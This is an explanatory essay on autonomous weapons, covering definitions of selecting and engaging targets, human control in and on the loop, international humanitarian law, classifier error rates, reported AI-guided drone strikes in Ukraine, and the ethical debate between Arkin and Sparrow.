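# Autonomous weapons without meaningful human control: the ethics of their development and use, and how to dispose of them safely

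## What autonomous weapons are and what human control means

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. An early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. More recent examples include armed drones that search an area for radars or vehicles and dive onto what they find. Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots". Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report of the governments' expert group affirms that complying with international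 law requires human judgement and control.

How much of the choice to kill or destroy may people hand over to a machine? This question arises throughout a weapon's life, including when people decide to build it, when somebody may have to answer for its mistakes, and when an army has to get rid of it.

### Selecting and engaging

Most definitions of autonomous weapons rest on two "critical functions": selecting a target and engaging it, which means applying force to it. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, similarly defines them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian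 Law* (2026) as weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention".

According to the ICRC, the weapon's sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon strikes if the readings match a target profile, a generalised description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. Most of the moral and legal problems arise because the person who switched the weapon on therefore does not choose which particular object it will hit, and probably will not know exactly when or where.

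"Selecting" is an ambiguous word, though. The lawyer Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people still do part of the selecting. An operator picks a category, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the system then finds a particular member of it. People usually assume that these weapons do not set their own categories.

The US classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to the enemy aircraft the pilot has picked. The classification therefore depends on what counts as a specific group. The Department of Defense includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. The chair of the Geneva expert group made the same distinction in September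 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. A formation counts if the attackers have identified it themselves, but a class of objects from which the system chooses targets does not.

That distinction can become unclear within minutes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, they are arguably no longer engaging the group that a person selected, because software now has to work out which tanks belonged to it. The US directive does not settle the question.

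### Remote control, artificial intelligence and lethality

An aircraft with no pilot on board may still have a person choosing its targets. If the operator of a remotely operated aircraft chooses each target, the aircraft is no more autonomous in the relevant sense than one with a pilot on board. This is true even if the aircraft can fly itself. The ICRC does not count autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that someone has already chosen, as enough to make a weapon autonomous.

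Whether a weapon is autonomous is also a separate question from whether it uses artificial intelligence (AI). The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the definition shared by the US and the Red Cross covers purely mechanical devices, as well as the missiles that home in on radar transmissions, which armies have had for decades. Sophisticated AI can also be used in a weapon that is only semi-autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could adjust their flight after losing radio contact, recognise objects by computer vision and detonate on impact. Just Security reports that operators had nonetheless selected the final groups of targets on their screens. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters may be even more sophisticated, but it is not a weapon because it applies no force.

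Some definitions reserve the word "autonomous" for much more sophisticated machines. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political motive, since a government that defines autonomous weapons so narrowly can renounce them without giving anything up. The ministry has since softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood also object to the broad definition because, read literally, it could include a chatbot that picks people online and posts propaganda at them. They propose keeping the broad definition as a base and adding details, such as whether a weapon targets people or objects, as each purpose requires. The broad definition seems the right starting point for ethics, because nobody has chosen the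 particular target, whether the trigger is a neural network or a simple heat sensor.

The Geneva talks have had the word "lethal" in their title from the start. Many delegations, including Brazil, Norway and the Philippines, wanted to drop it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, they argued that lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon. They have a point, since a household hammer can kill, and a system that shoots only at missiles can kill someone with the falling debris. The characterisation that the expert group settled on in 2026 keeps the word and refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", but the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The US directive also covers non-lethal force.

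### In, on and off the loop

Military writers often describe human involvement by reference to a "loop", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not strike until a person approves. A remotely piloted drone works this way when its crew watches the video feed and releases each missile.

With a human *on* the loop, the weapon operates by itself while a person watches and can override it. Navies generally run close-in defence guns this way. According to Sari, the Phalanx searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. A supervisor can still cancel or suspend the attack. This arrangement suits incoming attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve every shot.

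When humans are *off* the loop (many writers say "out of the loop"), nobody can intervene after launch. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target to crash into. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing which one to hit.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, matches these positions to the Pentagon's terms: in the loop is semi-autonomous, on the loop is "human-supervised", and out of the loop is "full autonomy". The primer contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, but the directive's own glossary classes both as autonomous because both can select and engage targets without further human input. A ship's gun that selects and fires at targets while a sailor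 supervises is therefore an autonomous weapon with a safeguard. How well this safeguard works depends on what the sailor can see and do in the seconds available.

The same weapon can also operate under different levels of human control. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that once a drone had identified a possible target, the operator had to make the final decision, which puts the human in the loop. A change of orders could presumably remove that requirement.

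Sources disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone operated autonomously in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its use there against supply convoys and retreating fighters without any data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer rejects that conclusion and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Just Security observes that technical capacity alone does not settle such cases.

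### The awkward case of landmines

A landmine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Someone arms it and walks away, and weight or contact sets it off, perhaps years later, without anyone having chosen the victim. The ICRC accepts this and calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense lists them among the exceptions to its directive.

Mines could arguably be left out of the definition of autonomous weapons. To select ordinarily means to choose between alternatives by some criterion, and a pressure plate hardly chooses. But an anti-tank mine that explodes under a tank and not under a person's foot is applying a criterion, though a very crude one. A stronger reason to leave mines out may be the practical one that they already have their own treaties, including the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines.

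Whether mines count as autonomous weapons matters mainly because of the precedent they set. Armies have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and the ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable. In response, states first restricted mines and then banned anti-personnel mines entirely. If mines are autonomous weapons, this history is direct evidence of what happens when people leave such weapons unattended, but anyone who rejects that classification will treat it as a loose analogy.

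### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules come up often in discussions of autonomous weapons.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. If enemy soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks and a commander sends out a weapon to strike trucks of that shape, it may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A target's status can also change between launch and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Tanks, warships and military radars are easier cases, because they are military objectives by their nature and seldom stop being so. People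 are the hardest case, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to fire.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A tank parked against an occupied apartment block matches the target profile as well as the same tank alone in a field, but destroying it there might be unlawful. Whether the attack is lawful could also depend on the state of the battle, since a tank about to join an assault matters more than one left behind by a retreating army.

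*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. If troops were sleeping in a hotel last week, the commander has to check that they are still there before ordering a strike, and should consider whether attacking at another hour would endanger fewer people in the street.

All this is demanding even when the attacker knows the specific target, and it is harder with an autonomous weapon because the attacker knows only the category. The ICRC concludes that users must judge in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its operation, and that they can do so only under strict limits on targets and surroundings. Sari disagrees about the timing, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it before the weapon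 has found one. If Sari is right, either a person or the machine has to do some of the checking after launch.

### Human control, and three questions to keep apart

Meaningful human control is enough control that a strike reflects an informed human decision for which someone can be held accountable. Scholars and governments dispute the exact conditions, and the US prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Meaningful control is different from having a human in the loop, since an operator who approves strikes without knowing what is on the screen is in the loop but has very little control.

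People debating autonomous weapons tend to conflate whether a weapon is lawful, whether using it is moral, and whether it works reliably.

A weapon can be unlawful by nature or because of how it is used. It is unlawful by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this is likely true of weapons whose machine learning changes how they function after launch in ways the user could not foresee. Far more often, the issue is a lawful weapon used in an unlawful attack. A munition that seeks out a type of troop carrier may be lawful in empty desert but indiscriminate on a road where civilian vehicles could trigger it. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States used the example of a missile that finds and engages enemy tanks to ask whether people's concerns are about the type of weapon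 or about how someone uses it.

A weapon is reliable if it does what its designers and users intended. The Department of Defense lists many possible causes of failure, including software errors, jamming, decoys, human mistakes and unanticipated situations. A reliable weapon can still do something terrible. If its target profile is "utility truck" and it hits every utility truck, it has worked exactly as designed. However, a sufficiently unpredictable weapon is unlawful as well as unreliable, because no one can aim it.

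Neither answer settles the moral question. Someone may believe that a machine wrongs the soldier it kills even if it never malfunctions and strikes only lawful targets, and better sensors would not answer that objection. The claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians, by contrast, depends on how the weapons perform, so trials or combat records could show it to be false.

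## How a weapon selects and strikes a target without an operator

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to find and destroy rocket launchers that the enemy moves along a country road at night. Before launch, the commander sets an area (twelve kilometres of the road), a time (two hours from midnight) and a target profile (the size, shape and heat of one kind of launcher). Nobody intervenes after launch. In *Target profiles*, a discussion paper for the British campaign group Article 36, Moyes (2019) calls what the drone then does the "sensor-analysis-force process".

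The drone first has to reach the road. At launch, the commander knows only what the latest scout reports or satellite images showed there, which may be an hour out of date. A convoy of evacuees could have turned onto the road since then.

Over the road, the drone's sensors start detecting objects. The commander knows what kind of sensors the drone carries and roughly how well they work in fog or among trees, but does not see what they detect tonight.

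Software then compares each object with the profile and scores how closely it matches, say 0.83. Article 36 (2019) points out that profiles typically rely on proxies, measurable features that stand in for the target itself. The proxy for a launcher might be a long, warm vehicle with something bulky on the back, so a timber lorry could also score highly. The commander may know how often the software confused the two in trials, but not how it will score a particular lorry in the area.

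Someone also has to set the score above which the drone attacks. With a threshold of 0.6, it will attack more launchers but also more timber lorries than with a threshold of 0.95. Choosing the threshold amounts to deciding how many wrong strikes to accept for each right one, and an engineer may have done this months before the attack.

If the score exceeds the threshold, the drone dives at the target. The commander does not learn where or when it struck until afterwards, and may never learn what it hit, because a drone without a radio link cannot send back pictures.

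Article 36 calls this a "window of uncertainty". The ICRC (2019) adds that the uncertainty grows as the surroundings or the task become more complex and as the weapon is allowed to operate for longer or over a wider area. The commander could reduce the uncertainty by cutting the search from two hours to ten minutes, and from twelve kilometres to one bend where scouts have just seen a launcher. But the commander is sending the drone to search, and the tighter the limits, the less it can search.

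### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone resembling a model aeroplane flew towards a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officials and experts, including the forensic team that examined the wreckage, told The New York Times that no human pilot had guided the drone (Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

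According to them, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone did not reach that stage because it failed to steer round a nearby building.

The investigators inferred this partly because the drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report by a Russian news outlet in exile, adds that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. These computers cost a few hundred dollars, and their unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain, which the drones could use to stay on course. It also held code that, the officials said, revealed what kinds of object developers had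 trained the drones to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Some of the drones in these attacks failed to explode, which left a hazard on the ground but kept the hardware largely intact. Officials showed debris from two such drones to the reporters, who photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

The missing antennas do not prove autonomous targeting, because a drone without a radio can fly to fixed coordinates. It can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. Neither method involves selecting a target, and an onboard computer might only navigate. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, told Kramer that the Nvidia module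 was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems better proof, but its contents are known only from the officials' description. Nvidia could identify the computer but not what had been running on it. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

Other reports from the Ukrainian side fit the account. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and its officials date the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, said AI-driven drones of another model, the V2U, attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv, also in May. The account is probably right, but it depends heavily on one party to the war.

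Even if every detail is right, it is unclear whether the drone was autonomous or semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. Its operators chose a particular petrol station, and the tanks there might count as a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. But if the software would have attacked any propane tank it recognised, including one in a yard down the street, the drone was autonomous.

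People chose the petrol station as the target and the drone then failed in flight, so these deaths cannot be blamed on software mistaking a civilian for a soldier. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, for reasons that remain unclear.

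### Final-stage lock-on, and Ukraine's own tests

Most of the AI in drones in the Ukraine war only flies the drone into a target that a pilot has already chosen, over what soldiers call the "last mile". NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, which dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The pilot steered it by hand and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt track. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

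With lock-on, the operator has seen that car on that track moments before the strike. A lot can still go wrong in 18 seconds, but the operator is uncertain only about what happens in those seconds. In Zaporizhzhia, as far as anyone can tell, the operators had seen nothing of the scene when they launched.

There is little technical difference between a weapon that needs an operator's confirmation to strike and one that doesn't. The drone in NPR's test already recognises vehicles and tanks, though its makers say that humans select the target. AIN argues that removing the operator's confirmation is the only step left before such systems are fully autonomous, and that this step no longer depends on better hardware or software.

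Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said in an interview that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said Ukraine had used it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. As of late August, nobody had reported deaths from those strikes.

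An earlier Ukrainian test apparently did kill people. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays a New Scientist report, a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. If the report is accurate, the drones had almost no target profile. Their instructions did not exclude civilians or wounded soldiers, who could avoid attack only by being elsewhere.

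This test may explain why experts word their claims about Zaporizhzhia carefully. Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a *Russian* drone with such a system, and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) similarly describes the first "Russian-inflicted" deaths without a human in the loop.

The technology has moved quickly. In March 2025, Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote in 2026, states that no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Perhaps the statements differ because the first also requires a machine to plan its own route and choose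 how to strike. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that have autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Guidance alone would not make them autonomous weapons, but Kryzhanivska adds that some of the newer Russian designs can also find and select targets.

### Why armies remove the operator

Jamming is the most pressing reason to remove the operator. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can drown out with noise on the same frequencies. CSIS calls this link a "tether" and the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. When it breaks, most of them crash or drift off course. Radio signals also reveal the drone to detectors, and drone pilots have become prime targets. The AI version of the Molniya, the cheap Russian drone used in Zaporizhzhia, has nothing to jam and emits no signal to detect. Ukraine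 therefore has to shoot it down (Euromaidan Press, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*, 2026), and interceptors cost far more than jamming.

Armies can counter jamming without full autonomy. Lock-on already guides the drone if its link fails in the final seconds. Both armies also fly drones connected to the pilot by a glass fibre, which jammers cannot affect, and Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. A fibre keeps the human in the loop, so an army that says jamming forced it to remove the operator should have to explain why a cable would not work.

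The case for autonomy is strongest for distant, moving targets. A cable's length limits how far a weapon can travel from its operator. AIN observes that without a cable or a radio network, an attacker deep in enemy territory can hit only fixed sites whose coordinates it already knows. A weapon that finds its own targets can attack moving vehicles.

Speed is another reason for weapons to work without an operator, as it already was for naval guns like the Phalanx. CSIS expects that as drones multiply, operators on ordinary battlefields will also be unable to keep up with the data or the pace of decisions.

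A typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. At that ratio, a hundred simultaneous strikes would need 300 to 600 people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Someone would still have to prepare the payload, but autonomy could remove the need for pilots, who are hard to train and whom the enemy hunts.

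### The same software in two places

Accuracy matters a great deal in a weapon that chooses its own targets, but accuracy figures are easy to misread. For example, a classifier (software that sorts objects into categories) sounds good if it detects 95% of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

If a weapon flags 95% of lawful targets and 2% of other objects, the share of flagged objects that are lawful targets depends on how common such targets are in the area. In an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets, the weapon would flag 19 of the 20 and about 20 of the other 980. Roughly half of the objects it flagged would be ones nobody may lawfully attack. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, it would flag 475 of them and 10 others, so 98% of the objects it flagged would be lawful targets.

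| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Lawful targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The software is identical in every row. If *p* is the proportion of objects that are lawful targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false identification, the share in the last column is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). It falls below half when *p* is less than *f* / (*d* + *f*), which here is about 2%. The same classifier might be acceptable against an armoured column in open country but indiscriminate in a town where a few military lorries are parked among hundreds of civilian ones. The manufacturer cannot know which conditions a mission will involve. The commander has to know roughly what is in the area, and may have to guess if it is a town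 at rush hour.

Raising the threshold reduces false identifications, but the weapon also misses more lawful targets. Suppose a stricter setting cuts detection to 70% and false identifications to 0.2%. In the area with 20 lawful targets, the weapon now flags 14 of them and about 2 other objects. That is a much better ratio, but the weapon misses the other six lawful targets.

A commander with plenty of cheap drones may see little reason to be strict about errors. AIN argues that even a 25% error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough drones, because the numbers make up for it. Extra drones do make up for missed targets, since another drone can try again, but ten times as many drones searching ten times as many places will also hit roughly ten times as many of the wrong things.

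### Unfamiliar conditions and decoys

The 95% and 2% rates are reliable only in conditions like those in which they were measured. Developers train a classifier on thousands of example images, from which it learns patterns that no programmer wrote down. Snow, smoke, an unusual angle or a tarpaulin can disrupt those patterns. The software may then give a high score to a kind of object that was not in the examples, because the score measures resemblance to the examples and not whether they were relevant. If bad weather raised the rate of false identification from 2% to 10%, the weapon in the area with 20 lawful targets would flag 98 wrong objects alongside its 19 right ones. The weapon's legal review should consider how far trials can rule this out.

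A drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated training is cheap and can cover many situations, but only those that somebody thought to simulate. It is impossible to say whether the training had anything to do with the wall.

An enemy will also try to cause errors on purpose. A decoy only has to reproduce the features the weapon uses to identify a rocket launcher, so a wooden frame with a heater inside may be enough, even if it would not fool a person standing next to it. Armies can also disguise real launchers as civilian lorries, which tempts the attacker to widen the target profile until it includes actual civilian lorries. Decoys and disguises fool human pilots too, but pilots differ from one another, and one who has been tricked can warn the rest.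 Drones running the same software all have the same weakness until someone updates it.

### What recognition leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would identify only what an object is, and whether an attack on it is lawful depends on more than that. Article 36 (2019), in a separate paper on targeting people, gives the example of a firearm. Detecting one does not make the person holding it a lawful target, even when the software also takes account of clothing, gestures, height and location, because the holder might be a police officer or a farmer.

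Proportionality is even harder for software to assess, because it requires comparing the military advantage of an attack with the expected harm to civilians, and a camera can show at most one of these. Even if the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia had been supplying army vehicles and were a military objective, the attacker would still have had to consider whether the advantage of destroying them justified the expected harm to anyone filling up a car. Code that recognises propane tanks doesn't estimate either the advantage or the harm.

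Better software could do part of the work by counting the people near a target and estimating the blast. SIPRI (2023), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute, found that states seem to agree that the law allows people to use autonomous functions to inform such judgements. But participants in SIPRI's workshop held that some rules require judgements about context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The ICRC (2026) goes further and insists that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine.

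Assessing a strike's military advantage is harder to automate than estimating civilian harm, because the advantage changes with the battle. If the enemy has already crossed the bridge that a drone is on its way to destroy, a commander with a radio link can call the drone back. A drone built without an antenna to prevent jamming can't receive that order and will carry on to the bridge.

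## Would autonomous weapons make war less deadly or more?

Some roboticists and philosophers think war would kill fewer civilians if machines replaced soldiers, because frightened and angry soldiers are dangerous. A drone that nobody can call back is dangerous too.

### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gave the best-known version of this argument. It has four steps:

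1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, largely because of fear, anger, stress and the wish to stay alive.
2. A machine needs none of these, and it can have better sensors than a person and combine information faster.
3. Engineers can therefore build machines that obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
4. Such machines would kill fewer civilians, so the research is worth pursuing.

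A soldier at a checkpoint may die if they wait to find out who is in a car speeding towards them. A robot could wait, because losing it costs only money. Arkin also mentions the crew of the US warship Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, seemingly in part because people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Machines may not be free of this fault. A classifier makes a rather similar mistake when it gives a timber lorry a high score because the lorry resembles the rocket launchers in its training images.

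Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey. In 2006 an Army team questioned 1,320 US soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them, or damaging Iraqi property, when there was no need. Well over a third thought the military should allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to obtain important information about insurgents, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Other answers that Arkin reports differed between soldiers and Marines:

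| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

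An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people. The exact figures are a little uncertain, because Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report from the same survey that 44% of soldiers would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55%.

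The survey is weaker evidence about killing than it first appears, because it covered kicks, broken property and opinions. It did not measure how often soldiers shot civilians, or how many of the resulting deaths came from rage and how many from honest mistakes. That distinction matters because a drone would not act out of rage but may make more honest mistakes than a soldier.

Soldiers can also improve. Warner and colleagues studied a training session of 60 to 90 minutes that an infantry brigade held in Iraq in the winter of 2007–08. Officers showed their own troops clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led discussions about them. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 surveyed soldiers said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property. Three months afterwards, 5.0% of 421 soldiers said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant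 rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. There was no untrained group for comparison, and the training might have made soldiers less willing to admit misconduct. Heavy combat was also the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a quieter few months could explain some of the fall. Still, if such a short session caused even half of these changes, engineers who promise to outperform soldiers will have to beat a standard that can rise.

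### Arkin's missing evidence

The third step is a prediction, and Arkin acknowledges that it "is too early to tell whether this venture will be successful." Arkin lists problems that engineers still had to solve, such as turning the laws of war into rules that a machine could apply in real time and building software that could tell combatants from non-combatants. Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software meant to keep the weapon within ethical limits.

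The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, doubts that this could work in most wars. A weapon targeting armed men must distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella, and even a real rifle does not prove that its owner is a fighter. A badly wounded soldier may look to its sensors like one lying in ambush. A sinking warship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat may have the same radar profile as one about to fire. Arkin suggests that a person could monitor the machine's reasoning and step in, and others have proposed that it call for help when it is unsure. Sparrow replies that noticing a morally difficult case requires the same judgement that the machine lacks for deciding it. Calling for help also takes time and a radio link, and armies want autonomous weapons largely to avoid the delay and the dependence on a link.

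The philosopher Erich Riesen, who defends developing these weapons in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), thinks this objection mistakes the machine's purpose. In his view, the machine has to reliably carry out judgements that people made beforehand about what counts as surrender or how much civilian harm is acceptable, and only testing can show whether it does. This is a good reply for a weapon that attacks radars, since people can decide in advance that an enemy radar is a target. It is less convincing when the right decision depends on what happened a few minutes ago.

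Sparrow accepts part of Arkin's case too. Few civilians travel by submarine, and tanks, artillery and military aircraft look unlike most civilian vehicles on radar or infrared. Sparrow thinks that in a confined area that civilians have left, autonomous weapons might distinguish targets even better than people do. So Arkin may be right about tank battles in open country. But the soldiers in the Army survey were fighting insurgents among civilians, and Sparrow thinks machines will fail to distinguish targets there for the foreseeable future.

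Some people who build AI share the doubts. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing the AI company Anthropic to let the military use its models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to supply them for fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Amodei wrote that without proper oversight such weapons could not show the critical judgement of "our highly trained, professional troops". That is nearly the reverse of Arkin's view of the troops. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded by calling Amodei a liar who wanted to control the US military personally. But Amodei was objecting to the technology of the day. In a passage reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national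 defence and offered to help make them more reliable. His objection also concerned the most advanced general models, and a drone that only has to recognise a radar or a propane tank can run much simpler software.

### A person and a machine together

Arkin compares a machine with a soldier, but an army can also use both. Most of the advantages Arkin lists do not depend on removing the person who decides. A remotely piloted drone has no life to lose either. Its pilot can use the same sensors, and the same software can combine the data and warn the pilot of conflicting evidence. Arkin also suggests that robots serving alongside soldiers could watch for crimes and report them, which they could do unarmed.

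Suppose a pilot mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for targets and a classifier mistakes 2% of them. If the drone fires only when both agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, it will attack 0.1% of civilian vehicles, a twentieth of what the classifier would attack alone. The drone will also miss more real targets. If the pilot recognises 90% of them and the classifier 95%, they will agree on only about 86%. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because fog and good disguises fool both, so the drone will attack more than 0.1% of civilian vehicles. If a tired pilot approves everything the classifier flags, the rate returns to 2%. Arkin would need evidence that the machine does better alone than with a competent person checking it, which the Army survey cannot provide.

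Sparrow thinks that sparing more civilians than human soldiers do would not be enough to justify autonomous weapons. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others usually kill three. Similarly, an army that expects a weapon to attack civilians unlawfully cannot excuse using it on the grounds that its troops are worse. In Sparrow's view, Arkin's argument works only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters. That claim seems too strong. A commander who must choose between two ways of making the same justified attack has a good reason to prefer the one that kills fewer civilians, whatever else matters. But that reason applies when the attack has to happen, and gives little support to weapons that make new attacks possible.

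Some defenders of drones argue instead that the civilians in danger prefer them. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, since these people were choosing between two threats and had asked for neither. Sparrow is right that such consent is coerced, but their preference would still be evidence about which threat was worse.

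### What commanders owe their own troops

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, starts from the safety of soldiers. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes his *principle of unnecessary risk*. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that do not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse, and must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. A remotely piloted aircraft can often do the work of a crewed one without endangering a crew. Strawser concludes that armies have a duty to use such aircraft in justified operations if they lose no significant capability by doing so.

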